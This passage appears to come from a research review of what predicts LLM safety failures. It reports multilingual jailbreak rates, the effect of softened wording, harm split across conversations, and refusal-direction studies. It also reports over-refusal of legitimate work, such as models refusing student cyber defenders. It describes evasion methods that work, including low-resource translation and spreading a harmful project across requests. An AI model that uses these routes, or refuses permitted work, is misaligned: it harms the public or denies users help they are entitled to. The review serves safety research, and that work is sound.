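Nawal and colleagues also translated the request while leaving the page in English, and added Lao and Haitian Creole to the languages tested. The table gives the share of requests for which models fetched the page and the share of the resulting answers that were harmful.

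| Models | Request language | Fetched the page | Harmful answers after fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four closed models | English | 39.1% | 46.5% |
| | Chinese and Hindi | 43.7% | 67.2% |
| | Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole | 70.9% | 60.7% |
| Two open models, 27 to 31 billion parameters | English | 33.1% | 56.0% |
| | Chinese and Hindi | 41.0% | 64.2% |
| | Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole | 39.9% | 62.8% |
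| Four open models, 3 to 14 billion parameters | English | 61.7% | 64.3% |
| | Chinese and Hindi | 75.6% | 58.4% |
| | Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole | 92.1% | 52.7% |

This brings back the 2023 pattern for the closed models. Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the page and then gave a harmful answer for about 9% of requests in English and 62% in Igbo. It failed on less than 5% of MultiJail requests in Zhang and colleagues' study, where it had no tools. The corresponding rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash are about 29% in English and 37% in Igbo, a much smaller gap than Faruna's refusal rates suggest.

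The closed models fetched pages for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but their rate for harmful requests nearly doubled in Igbo, so they weren't simply fetching more pages for every request. They also used the tool more often outside English when the request named no page. Poor translation doesn't explain the change either. Across all ten models, the increase for Igbo was 27.5 points, and it was still 23.3 points when Nawal and colleagues kept only the translations that automated judges rated most faithful. No native speakers checked the translations, though.

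Part of the increase in harmful answers probably comes from the answer language. When the request was in Chinese or Hindi, the closed models answered in English only about 6% of the time. In these two languages, changing the answer language alone raised the share of harmful answers by 12.3 points, and translating the request raised it by 20.7 points. The two experiments cover different sets of cases, so the figures show only roughly how much the answer language contributes.

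The smaller open models gave fewer harmful answers in low-resource languages, mostly because they understood less. Nawal and colleagues asked each model to state in English the aim of a request. The four smallest models managed this for 99.2% of English requests but for only 10% to 48% in the four low-resource languages. On requests they understood, their rate of harmful answers was about the same in English (67.9%) and the low-resource languages (71.0%). On requests they did not understand, it fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in the low-resource languages. These rates exclude requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

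When these models had to answer in Igbo or Swahili, an automated audit classified only 17.9% of their non-harmful answers as refusals and 79.2% as unusable text or complaints about the language. It classified 81% to 91% of the closed models' non-harmful answers as refusals. Nobody checked the audit's categories against human labels, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

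### Where language still predicts failure

For direct requests in ordinary chat, language is now a poor predictor of failure in recent OpenAI and Anthropic models. The gaps between languages are somewhat larger in Gemini models. Among open models, Mistral Large 3, Llama 3.1 8B and EXAONE 3.5 7.8B still fail more often in low-resource languages, and several large models fail modestly more often in Korean. English is often the riskiest language for Grok.

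Language predicts failure best in closed models with web access, especially in Igbo, Lao and Haitian Creole, where these models became much more willing to fetch harmful pages. This evidence comes from four models that predate GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash. AFRIGUARD found small gaps in African languages for those two newer models, but it tested only their written replies, so its results don't show that they would be equally safe with tools.

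The low failure rates of small models in Somali don't reliably predict those of more capable models, which could either refuse or give real help.

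## Do specificity and dual use predict failure?

Models refuse requests for usable material, such as a procedure or a template, more readily than requests for an explanation of the same topic. They also refuse more readily when a request states a harmful purpose plainly. When the same purpose is less plain, they often give real help, which is a failure of safety training. It is harder to tell whether explaining a sensitive topic is a failure, because doing so is often right.

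### Detail, usability and purpose

A "specific" request may be detailed, ask for something usable, or have a clear purpose, and these properties can vary separately. A one-line request for a forged invoice asks for something usable, while a page of precise questions about the history of invoice fraud may ask only for an explanation. The purpose can be unclear in either case. For example, an auditor who trains staff to spot forgeries might want the same sample invoice as a forger.

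### Rewriting requests for usable material

The best evidence on usability comes from experiments that Jordan ran in August 2026 as part of the study of nine production models described earlier. Jordan gave six of the nine models 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks. Two model judges then labelled the refused prompts by what a fully cooperative answer would contain. Of the refused prompts on which the judges agreed, 91.7% were operational, meaning that they asked for something usable.

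The judges labelled only refused prompts, so that figure alone doesn't show that models refuse operational requests more often than others. If 90% of the answered prompts were operational too, models would refuse operational requests at almost the same rate as others.

In a second experiment, Jordan changed the requests themselves. Jordan gave each model four more chances to answer the prompts it had refused, and kept those it sometimes answered and sometimes refused. This left 400 model-prompt pairs, and the judges agreed that 324 of them were operational. For 265 of these, Jordan obtained a model-written version that asked for an explanation of the same topic and passed a check. Jordan then gave each model its rewritten prompts four times.

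Rewriting removed the refusal in 263 of the 265 cases, or 257 if any disagreement between the judges counts as a refusal. The models answered only about a quarter of the original prompts when given them again. Because Jordan had selected the prompts partly for being refused, the models would have answered some of them on a retest by chance, but chance would account for only about 29 of the 265.

Jordan sorted the benchmark prompts into a benign tier of 5,914, a controversial tier of 1,149 and a harmful tier of 601, and rewrote requests only from the benign and controversial tiers. Many of the original refusals were therefore probably over-refusals, which a developer would want to remove. The experiment also covered only refused prompts that the model sometimes answered, which made up between 2% and 15% of refused prompts, depending on the model. The result may not hold for requests that a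 model refuses every time.

Rewriting a request also changes its wording, which can affect refusals on its own. Jordan could have separated the two effects by testing a paraphrase that still asked for something usable, but didn't. Usability probably explains most of the change, since almost every rewritten request succeeded on every model, while the effects of most rewordings vary widely.

Even in the harmful tier, answering a request for an explanation isn't necessarily a safety failure, because a general account of how a crime works may fall well short of substantial help. OpenAI's rules, as Yuan and colleagues describe them, allow a broad overview of commonly known methods of car theft but not highly actionable guidance. Jordan's judges recorded whether the user got what they asked for, not how much harm the answer could do. The experiment therefore shows that usability predicts refusal,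 but not that it predicts safety failure.

### Explanations that give too much

Some explanations are unsafe. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of requests and tested 20 models on them. Each set has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, all with the same level of detail and complexity. A set counted as safe only if the replies to all three versions were safe. By this measure, models did best on tasks that asked for a plan or procedure and considerably worse on explanations and troubleshooting.

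Uppaal and colleagues also sorted the replies to the dual-use versions by the kind of help they gave. Outright refusals were very rare. In more than half of the replies, the model turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it, and a model judge rated 19% of these replies unsafe. About 22% of the replies stayed on the original topic but were only general, and the judge rated 58% of them unsafe. Direct answers were about as common, and the judge rated 52% of them unsafe.

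Leaving out the practical steps therefore did not make an answer reliably safe. This doesn't show that general answers are more dangerous than direct ones, because models may switch to general answers on the riskiest requests. Dual-use replies are the hardest to score. On a harm scale from 0 to 3, the judge's average error against human ratings was 0.78 for these replies and about 0.2 for the others. The human raters also disagreed more about them.

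These findings are compatible with Jordan's if asking for a procedure makes a model more likely to refuse than asking for an explanation does. A benchmark made up mostly of operational requests would then miss many failures. Neither study isolates the effect of detail, because Uppaal and colleagues held it constant and Jordan's rewriting may have changed it along with usability.

### How plainly a request states its purpose

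Safety training fails far more often when a request states the same harmful aim less plainly. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested Gemma 4 31B on 647 harmful requests at three levels of plainness. The model answered 1.9% of the plainest versions, 11.0% of the middle ones and 52.6% of the least plain.

A request counted as answered if any of eight replies complied, so these rates are higher than single replies would give. But most of the answers were real failures. For 86% of the requests that the model refused in their plainest form and answered in a softer one, two automated graders both found a harmful answer. Karne had the graders judge each answer against the original request, so a harmless answer to a milder question would not have counted toward the 86%.

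Models also differ in whether they have learned to refuse requests that plainly state a harmful purpose. Weidener and colleagues added 15 requests to their protein-design tasks, each with an explicit harmful aim, no legitimate context and a demand for something actionable. Eight of the 19 models refused these requests at least 95% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused about 1% of the time.

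### Dual use and signal detection

A legitimate user and a malicious one may word a dual-use request almost identically. Signal detection theory helps explain the errors that follow. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes the theory as a model of an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Here the observer is the language model, the evidence is how harmful a request appears, and reporting a signal means refusing.

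Two quantities describe the model's behaviour:

- Discriminability, *d′*, is how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones. It is the distance between the average evidence for each kind, in standard deviations.
- Response bias, *c*, is how readily the model refuses. It is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages, and a lower value means that the model refuses more readily.

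If *H* is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *F* is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, then

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and *c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)].

The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

Suppose a model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. Its *d′* is 2 and its *c* is 0. If it gives substantial help with every harmful request it doesn't refuse, its failure rate is 16%. The table compares this model with three others.

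| Model | *d′* | *c* | Failure rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| Refuses more readily | 2 | −0.5 | 7% | 31% |
| Discriminates better | 3 | 0 | 7% | 7% |
| Discriminates poorly, refuses very readily | 1 | −1 | 7% | 69% |

Making the original model stricter cuts its failure rate by more than half but almost doubles over-refusal. Better discrimination between harmful and harmless requests cuts the failure rate by the same amount and also reduces over-refusal. Discriminability is likely to be low on dual-use requests. If it is only 1, the model must refuse 69% of harmless requests to keep its failure rate at 7%.

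If a legitimate and a malicious user send identical words with no other context, discriminability is zero. A model that refuses such a request 90% of the time complies with 10% of malicious users and refuses 90% of legitimate ones. Dual-use ambiguity therefore predicts errors, but the model's threshold determines whether they are mostly failures or over-refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas found a near-zero correlation between over-refusal and failure across models. This is compatible with a trade-off within each model, because models can differ in both discriminability and threshold.

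In Weidener and colleagues' main test of protein-design tasks, the models that refused most often were not the best at separating risky tasks from harmless ones. Grok 4.20 ranked only seventh in overall refusals, but it refused the riskiest tasks 79 percentage points more often than the harmless ones, the widest gap of any model. For Claude Opus 4.7, this gap was 65% smaller than for earlier versions, and the model was no better at detecting the riskiest tasks.

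Safety training doesn't always fail more often on dual-use requests than on plainly dangerous ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the model Beam on SecureBio's biology benchmark, in which a model should refuse both catastrophic and dual-use requests from general users. Beam refused 62.9% of 249 catastrophic requests and 67.3% of 149 dual-use ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

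### System prompts mostly change the threshold

Developers can change a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's request, to influence its refusals without retraining it. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) examines whether such instructions help models tell harmful requests from harmless ones or only make them refuse more.

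This November 2026 study used 72 system prompts in eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each family had vague prompts, explicit prompts, and explicit prompts with a rule for uncertain cases. Ten open models received 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests under every system prompt. Three frontier models received much smaller samples.

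The table gives each factor's effect size as partial eta squared, which is the share of variation the factor explains after excluding what the other factors explain.

| Factor | Effect on discriminability | Effect on response bias |
|---|---|---|
| Which model it is | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Family of system prompt | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Clarity of system prompt | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.19 |

All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that put refusing first than under prompts that put answering first, and average *c* fell from 0.55 to 0.30. At the study's average discriminability of about 2.37, that drop lowers the share of harmful requests a model doesn't refuse from about 26% to 19% and raises over-refusal from about 4% to 7%. Clearer instructions similarly lowered average *c*, from 0.51 to 0.36, but hardly changed discriminability.

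In a regression that includes each request's harmfulness, a change in response bias would mainly move the intercept, while a change in discriminability would alter the coefficient for harmfulness. These results suggest that a new system prompt mostly changes response bias. If so, a predictor fitted under one system prompt could still rank requests fairly well under another, even though its predicted failure rates would be wrong.

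Gupta and Tanwisuth tested each frontier model on only 28 to 30 requests, of which no more than ten were harmful, so the differences between those models' scores mean little. They also counted all replies other than refusals alike, including clarifying questions and safe partial help, so the 26% and 19% are not failure rates. Their judge, a small model given only the reply, agreed with a human on 69% of 105 replies from the frontier models (kappa 0.56), and most of the disagreements involved safe help. These problems affect absolute rates more than the comparison between prompts, and the main pattern held when they restricted all the models to the same 28 requests.

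### Refusing cyber defenders

Cybersecurity has a particularly severe dual-use problem, because defenders have to discuss the same tools and techniques as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, so every refusal was an over-refusal.

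The three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained security vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. These rates come from keyword matching and include vague answers that avoided practical detail, so outright refusals were less common.

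Some of the vocabulary effect may come from the task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system, 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software and none of those about analysing logs. People who analyse malicious software are more likely to use words such as "payload". Campbell and colleagues compared the rates without adjusting for the task. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) argues that refusal training can teach a model to react to surface cues, so the words could also matter in their own right.

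The published rates imply that about 5% of the conversations contained security vocabulary, and that these conversations produced about one in eight refusals. Security words can nearly triple the chance of refusal, but most refused requests don't contain them. This helps explain why a classifier that used only vocabulary and claims of authorisation predicted refusals barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.57. A classifier that used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a whole prompt as a list of numbers, reached 0.83.

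The model refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised, compared with 11.6% of other requests. When Campbell and colleagues rephrased refused requests to remove the claim, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. However, they appear to have retested only refused requests, and a second try alone would probably have lowered the rate somewhat. The model refused 50% of requests that had both security vocabulary and a claim of authorisation, but the published rates imply that there were only about ten of these.

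Without a matching set of malicious requests, the study cannot show whether the models were poor at telling malicious requests from legitimate ones or refused too readily overall. It does show that a request's topic alone is too crude a basis for refusal. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging requests on several dimensions of their value to attackers and defenders, which a developer could weigh according to how much risk it accepts.

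### Safe completion

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Safe completion, which OpenAI used to train GPT-5, instead lets the model give the safe part of an answer. During supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to answer harmless requests fully, to give general guidance without practical detail on restricted subjects, and to refuse and offer alternatives when it can't help safely. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward described earlier, which multiplies safety by helpfulness.

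Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion by training one version of a reasoning model with it and another to refuse or comply, with no other differences between the two. They evaluated both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four replies to each. Safe completion made replies to dual-use prompts safer and had little effect on safety for benign and malicious ones, though safety declined slightly on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Among safe replies to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, mostly because the model offered alternatives instead of a bare refusal.

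The gains were larger when Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with the older o3. The share of safe replies rose by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. But GPT-5 was also more capable and had different training data, so safe completion may explain only part of this improvement.

OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the automated judge applied the company's own policy. As a check, human reviewers who did not see the policy rated replies to 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's. They also found the safe-completion reply more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained reply more helpful 30% of the time.

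Safe completion also made the remaining failures less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A failure rate that only counts replies as safe or unsafe doesn't measure this difference. If two models each gave unsafe replies to 10% of requests, their failure rates would be the same, but at these proportions one would give moderately or highly harmful replies to about 1.5% of requests and the other to about 4.3%.

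The method also makes failures harder to count, because a partial answer isn't a refusal but may not be substantial help either. In Weidener and colleagues' protein-design test, the refusal rate was 30.2% when partial help did not count as refusal and 47.3% when it did. Half of the 18 frontier models often gave hedged, partial help with the riskiest tasks. Two studies can report very different failure rates for models that behave identically if only one study counts partial answers as failures.

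Scoring the content of the reply, as ROK-FORTRESS does with its weighted questions, avoids this problem. It is also necessary because models trained to give safe partial answers sometimes include too much. Uppaal and colleagues gave each model the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 more often classified a restricted answer or refusal as appropriate, though it had given neither. Other models more often judged that no restrictions were needed. Models that identify the appropriate response but don't give it need training to act on their own judgement, while those that miss the need for restrictions need to recognise risk better.

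### Requests that are harmful only in combination

Some requests are harmful only in combination, so no property of a single request can predict the harm. For example, a person might split a dangerous project across separate conversations and ask in each one for something a student or an engineer could reasonably want. A judge that scores one reply at a time would record no failures, even if the replies together gave substantial help.

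A related problem occurs within a single task, when the text looks routine and the hazard becomes clear only from an attached file. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BioSecBench-Refusal* with 46 biology tasks that concealed a hazard and 61 legitimate ones adapted from published research. They ran ten models as agents that could read files and use tools, in 16 combinations of model and supporting software.

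Refusal rates ranged from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards and from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks. Nearly every combination refused the legitimate tasks more often, so its discriminability on this test was below zero. This is partly because the test's legitimate tasks often contained alarming vocabulary by design, while the hazardous ones avoided it. The results show how heavily refusals depended on the visible text, but they don't estimate how well these systems handle ordinary biology requests.

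Most of the refusals came from external filters that acted before the model could read the data. For GPT-5.5, filters blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, while the model itself declined 4%. When Wintermute and colleagues asked the agents to judge the tasks instead of performing them, GPT-5.5 and Grok identified slightly more of the hazards (14.5% to 19.6%, compared with 13%). So reading the data may help, but the filters left too few cases to tell how much.

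Signal detection theory suggests why the history matters when a hazard is spread across several requests. Suppose each request provides weak, independent evidence of a harmful project, with a discriminability of 0.5. With an unbiased threshold, a model that judges one request alone will be wrong about 40% of the time. Combined discriminability grows with the square root of the number of requests, so judging 16 requests together raises it to 2 and lowers the error rate to 16%. Real requests from one user are rarely independent, so the actual gain would probably be smaller. To get any gain, a provider would have to connect requests across conversations and sometimes across accounts.

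## Does distance from the training examples predict failure?

In several experiments, models fail more often on requests unlike the examples in their refusal training. The pattern has large exceptions, though, and none of these experiments tests whether distance from those examples improves predictions of failure once a request's language, subject and wording are known.

Distance from the training examples could explain why the other properties matter. If most refusal examples are English commands about common crimes, then requests in Swahili, requests phrased as questions and requests about obscure harms are all far from them. Mismatched generalisation would then cause all three kinds of failure. Distance could also explain why the same rewording affects models differently, because each developer's examples cover a different range.

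Developers rarely publish their safety training examples, so researchers usually can't measure a request's distance from them directly. Researchers also have to separate two kinds of coverage, because a language may be rare in the general text a model learns from, which could stop the model from understanding a request, or rare in its refusal examples, which could stop it from refusing. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) treats these as distinct, untested explanations for differences in refusal between languages. Testing them would require training data broken down by language.

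### Ways to measure distance

The most direct measure compares the meanings of requests through their embeddings. If E(x) is the embedding of request x, the distance between two requests is

d(x, x′) = 1 − cos(E(x), E(x′)),

where cos is cosine similarity. A request's distance from a training set can then be its distance from the nearest example. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, report that GPT-3.5 failed more often on requests less similar to one it had refused, though that request may not have been in its training data. Embeddings can also place a harmful request close to a harmless one on the same topic, so a short distance doesn't mean that both deserve the same reply.

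A second measure is how improbable a language model finds the text. Perplexity expresses this for a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words):

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Perplexity is high for garbled or encoded text. But it measures distance from ordinary text, not from the refusal examples, so it is low for a fluent request even when those examples barely cover the subject.

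Researchers often use a language's share of web text to estimate how far it is from the training examples. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) calls a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1%. This share is a rough guide to the text a model was trained on, but it doesn't measure the model's refusal examples.

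"Low-resource" can also mean that a language has few speakers or little language technology. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested Qwen2.5 14B in five languages. The model did not refuse 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Yoruba has 47 million native speakers and Belarusian about 5 million, but Belarusian ranks higher on a scale of language-technology resources. The failure rates followed that scale rather than the number of speakers, although five languages and one model are weak evidence.

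The last measure comes from inside the model. Researchers compute a harmfulness direction v in the same way as the refusal directions described earlier, from the average activations for harmful requests (μ_H) and harmless ones (μ_N). The direction and a request's score s are

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖ and s(x) = h(x) · v,

where h(x) is the activation for request x. A higher score means that the request lies further towards the harmful group. The score shows how the model represents a request, not how far the request is from the refusal examples, and researchers can compute it only for models whose internals they can inspect.

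### Recognising harm and acting on it

Aziz and colleagues used this direction to study why refusals fail in low-resource languages. They gave three open models 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages.

| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource | Harmful refused, medium-resource | Harmful refused, low-resource | Harmless refused, high-resource | Harmless refused, low-resource |
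|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 0.9% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 1.7% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 0.6% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 1.1% | 9.8% |

A language's share of the web doesn't fully explain how often models refuse. Llama refused 57% of harmful requests in Japanese, a high-resource language, and 77% in Hebrew, a medium-resource one. Refusal rates also don't directly measure how often safety training fails, because a reply that isn't a refusal may be unusable, as most of the Llama model's Somali replies were.

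A direction computed only from the ten high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the others. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in all of them, including those in which the models rarely refused.

Harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5. Harmful requests average 8 in English and 4 in Amharic, while harmless requests average 2 in English and −2 in Amharic. The two groups are equally far apart in both languages, but most harmful requests in Amharic score too low to trigger refusal.

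Interventions on the activations support this account. Removing the direction cut the refusal rate for harmful requests in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. Adding it restored many refusals in low-resource languages, though this took a larger amount than in high-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues conclude that these models often represent the harm in a request but don't refuse it.

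That conclusion is probably too strong, because a purely downward shift would make refusals of harmless requests rarer, but they rose from about 1% to 10%. By the previous section's signal detection formulas, discriminability fell from about 3.5 to 1.1, while response bias rose only from about 0.6 to 0.7. The judge may have miscounted some of the extra refusals, since it tended to overcount them. Still, the models' behaviour distinguished harmful from harmless requests much less well in low-resource languages, so the problem isn't only a misplaced threshold.

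The balance also differs between models. Aziz and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations, then added the direction when the classifier labelled a request harmful and removed it otherwise. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%. In Gemma, 94% of the harmful requests that still got through were ones the classifier had labelled harmless. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled 68% of such requests harmful, but the model answered them even with the direction added.

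Ivanova's results suggest that recognition can be much weaker in some languages. She measured how cleanly harmful and harmless requests form separate groups, using the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for overlapping ones. The score was 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir. These scores can be consistent with the high AUCs, because two groups can overlap heavily overall and still differ along one direction. Adding the English refusal direction cut the share of requests not refused to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik, so a stronger signal alone was not enough in those two languages.

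A similar gap between recognition and action can arise within a single reply. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that several reasoning models keep a strong refusal signal early in their reasoning but lose it just before they answer. Mou and colleagues found the opposite gap in most of the 13 models they tested, which refused direct requests well but did worse when asked to judge harm in multiple-choice questions, a format far from typical refusal examples.

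### What a harmfulness score detects

A classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests may be detecting how people phrase them. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on the activations of seven open models. Accuracy exceeded 98% on requests from the same collections as the training data, but ranged from 0% to 43% on harmful requests from two other collections.

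The researchers then replaced the harmful content of requests with innocent content while keeping the grammar. The classifiers correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. When the researchers also paraphrased the innocent requests, accuracy on two of the collections recovered to between 83% and 100%. The classifiers had therefore learned the typical phrasing of harmful test requests.

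This matters for the 23-language study, whose harmful and harmless requests come from different collections. If the collections differ in style and translation preserves some of that difference, the AUC overstates how well the models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The interventions show that the direction affects refusal, but not that it represents only harm.

Accuracy at a fixed threshold can understate how well such classifiers work. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on several sources of harmful requests and tested them on a source they had left out. The AUC was 0.93 for a Llama model, 0.96 for a Qwen model and 0.74 for a Gemma model. A classifier can therefore rank unfamiliar requests fairly well even when its original threshold no longer works for them. The harmfulness scores in low-resource languages showed a similar pattern.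 David and Fomin, who work for the security company Zenity, don't claim that their classifiers detect harm itself.

### Refusals of harmless text at increasing distance

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* provides a more controlled test because the researchers chose the refusal examples themselves. They removed the harmful intent from each harmful training request, kept the harmless parts, and rewrote the result at three levels, each less similar to the original than the last. The table shows how often two models refused these harmless requests before and after training that gave refusals 20% of the weight and helpful replies 80%.

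| Harmless request | Llama 3 before | Llama 3 after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Slightly reworded | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| Some details removed | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Only the general aim kept | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

Someone had already removed most refusals from the Llama 3 model, so nearly all of its later refusals came from the new training. These became less common with distance from the training examples, mainly at the last step. Llama 2 already showed part of its decline before training. Training raised its refusal rate by 45 to 50 points for the first three versions and by 29 points for the last.

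When the training contained only refusals, distance hardly mattered for Llama 3, which still refused 96% of the least similar requests. So the effect of distance depends on what else the model learns. The least similar requests were also vaguer, which may have made them seem safer. Keyword matching identified the refusals, so the rates are approximate.

The same pattern appeared on unrelated harmless requests when similarity was measured by the model's activations. The requests that Llama 2 refused had activations closer to those of the altered training requests than the requests it answered did. All these results concern over-refusal. They suggest that refusals of harmful requests should also become rarer with distance from the training examples, but a harmful request keeps its harmful content however much its form changes, and the model may still refuse because of that content.

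### Training on known safety data

Researchers can test this on harmful requests when they know what the training data contained. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama 3.1 models on 800 or 5,000 harmful requests. In one version, the models learned to refuse plainly, and in the other they learned to reason about the request's safety before refusing. The researchers then tested the models on new direct requests and on four kinds of disguised request that were absent from the training data. The table gives the failure rate, averaged over the four disguises.

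| Model and training | Direct, 800 examples | Direct, 5,000 examples | Disguised, 800 examples | Disguised, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, plain refusals | 7.5% | 3.5% | 58% | 61% |
| 70B, plain refusals | 11.0% | 1.5% | 77% | 69% |
| 8B, reasoning | 0.5% | 0.0% | 24% | 16% |
| 70B, reasoning | 4.0% | 0.0% | 33% | 15% |

Training on just a few hundred plain refusals worked well for new direct requests, but not for requests in unfamiliar forms. Adding more reasoning examples helped with the unfamiliar forms, while adding more plain refusals didn't reliably help. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantity, because the larger training set also had a higher proportion of ordinary helpful examples.

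The models trained on plain refusals could sometimes refuse the disguised requests. When Wang, Qin and colleagues sampled 64 replies and kept the best one, the 8B model's average failure rate fell from 61% to 18%. They infer that the model has learned enough to refuse but doesn't apply what it learned consistently. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that refuses only 2% of the time has a 73% chance of refusing at least once in 64 tries.

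*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two reasoning-based training methods on a 7-billion-parameter model. With either method, the model refused every explicit harmful request, but it refused less reliably when it had to infer the harm from scattered pieces of text. Over-refusal rose from 1.6% to 36% with one method and 41% with the other.

Plain refusals may generalise poorly because a model can learn them without relying much on the request's content. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model learned to give one fixed refusal to harmful requests, including new ones, within about 100 training steps, and learned to give a fixed, unrelated sentence just as quickly. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that ten examples were enough to make reasoning models refuse effectively, which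 suggests that the training mostly activates knowledge the models already have.

#### Distance between subjects

Refusals can carry over to very different subjects. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3 8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, with no other harmful subject in the training data. The model's average rate of unsafe replies on three broad safety benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. This suggests that distance in subject does not strongly limit refusal training.

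But the model also refused 74% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 2%, so it may have learned to refuse anything that looks risky. A low failure rate on distant subjects is weak evidence of good generalisation unless the model also rarely refuses harmless requests.

#### Distance between languages

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested how well safety training transfers between 12 European languages. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from which others had removed the refusal direction, then trained a separate copy in each language on 2,889 requests about the same kinds of harm. Across the copies, the failure rate averaged 3.2% in the training language and 10.3% in the other eleven.

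The average supports a distance effect, and closely related pairs such as Polish and Czech had similar results. But distance alone can't explain why training transferred better in one direction than the other, since the distance between two languages is the same both ways. The copy trained in English failed on 6% of requests in Latvian, while the copy trained in Latvian failed on 35% of requests in English. Training in English gave the lowest failure rate in seven of the 12 languages, and training in the language itself worked best in only four languages. How well the model already knows the training language may matter more than how close that language is to the test language.

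A 70-billion-parameter model trained only on English examples failed an average of 9.1% of the time in the six lower-resource languages. Balanced training in all 12 languages cut that rate to 0.8%, but used 12 times as many examples. Training on every language except English used nearly as many and still left a rate of 2.9%, so the number of examples isn't the only factor. Both models may have retained traces of their original refusal training, which would make transfer look easier than it is. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found on two other models that safety training only in high-resource languages consistently did worse than training that also included other languages.

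### Whether distance adds predictive power

A direct test would be to add distance to a regression that already includes language, subject and wording, then check whether predictions for new requests improve. None of the studies above does this, so it is still unknown whether distance improves prediction beyond these three properties.

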